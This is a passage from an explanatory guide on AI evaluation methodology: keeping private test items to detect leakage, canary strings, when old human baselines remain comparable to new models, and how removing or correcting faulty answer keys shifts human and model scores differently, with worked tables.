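An evaluator can split the items at random, publish one half and keep the other private. The evaluator can still release people's scores on the private items, listed by item number, so that others can recalculate the human baseline. The private half also helps to reveal leakage. If each half has 200 items and a model scores 72% on the public half and 60% on the private half, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck.

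An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends private items to the company that runs it, so the company's terms should rule out storing the items or using them for training. For published items, the evaluator can put the same unusual string of characters, called a canary, in every file so that developers can find the files and remove them from their training data. This depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails if someone copies the items without the string.

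### Comparing an old baseline with a new model

A human baseline remains valid when a new model comes out. If 50 adults took a reasoning test in 2023, their scores are still a fair reference for a 2026 model that takes the same test under the same conditions. The comparison is no longer fair when something other than the model has changed.

| What changed | Example | How to repair the comparison |
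|---|---|---|
| Items | The model gets only the hardest 100 of 500 items | Recalculate the human score for those 100 |
| Answer format | Multiple choice becomes open-ended | Collect new human answers |
| Tools | The model can search the web, but people could not | Turn off the model's search, or test people with it |
| Scoring | The test has a new answer key | Rescore the stored human answers |
| Population | The claim is about accountants, but crowd workers took the test | Test accountants, or narrow the claim |
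| Exposure | The model may have trained on the answers | Use private items |

Several of these repairs are possible only if someone has kept the individual answers. An evaluator who has only a published average would have to test people again.

Developers sometimes change a benchmark to make it harder and more realistic. STREAM mentions that OpenAI did this for its report on the o3 model, replacing the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, with open-ended ones. A human score from the multiple-choice version would be too high for the new one, because people could no longer guess from a list of answers.

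Evaluators can't correct for a new format by subtracting the same number of points from every score. In the *HumanVQA* experiment, restoring the original answer options lowered models' scores by 18 to 26 points and people's scores by 16 to 21.

Reusing old grades takes even more care than reusing old answers, because different graders use the same scale differently. Suppose the second group of graders in the readability experiment, who gave the earlier system 3.85, had also given a later system 4.2. They would have considered the later system better, but it would look worse if its score were compared with the 4.71 that the earlier system got in the original study. Anyone adding a model to an old comparison should therefore have the new graders judge some of the old outputs as well.

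### When someone removes faulty items

Correcting a benchmark can change the human score and the model's score by different amounts. Suppose specialists find that the answer key is wrong for 20 of a test's 200 items. The average participant chose the key's wrong answer on three of those 20. The model chose it on 12, perhaps because the key was in its training data or because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the items.

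| | Average participant | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 138 of 200 (69%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| After removing the 20 items | 135 of 180 (75%) | 132 of 180 (73.3%) |
| After correcting the 20 keys instead | 149 of 200 (74.5%) | 137 of 200 (68.5%) |

The model was ahead on the original test, but people are ahead after either change. If $f$ is the share of items removed, $s$ the original score and $s_f$ the score on the removed items, removing them raises the score by

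$$\frac{f(s - s_f)}{1-f}$$

People gain 6 points because they scored only 15% on the faulty items, far below their overall 69%. The model scored 60% on them, not much below its overall 72%, so it gains only 1.3 points.

The model's new score of 73.3% is 1.7 points below the human average on the same 180 items. A gap that small could easily be due to chance on 180 items, so the fair conclusion is that the model and the average participant are about level. An evaluator who knew only the published human average of 69% might instead report that the model was more than 4 points ahead.

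Correcting the keys requires more data than removing the items, because the evaluator has to know which answer each person chose, not only whether it matched the old key. In this example, 14 of the average participant's 20 answers match the corrected keys, compared with 5 of the model's. Anyone who corrects a benchmark should give it a new version number, list the changed items and publish a new human score with it. They should also keep the old version available so that readers can interpret earlier results.
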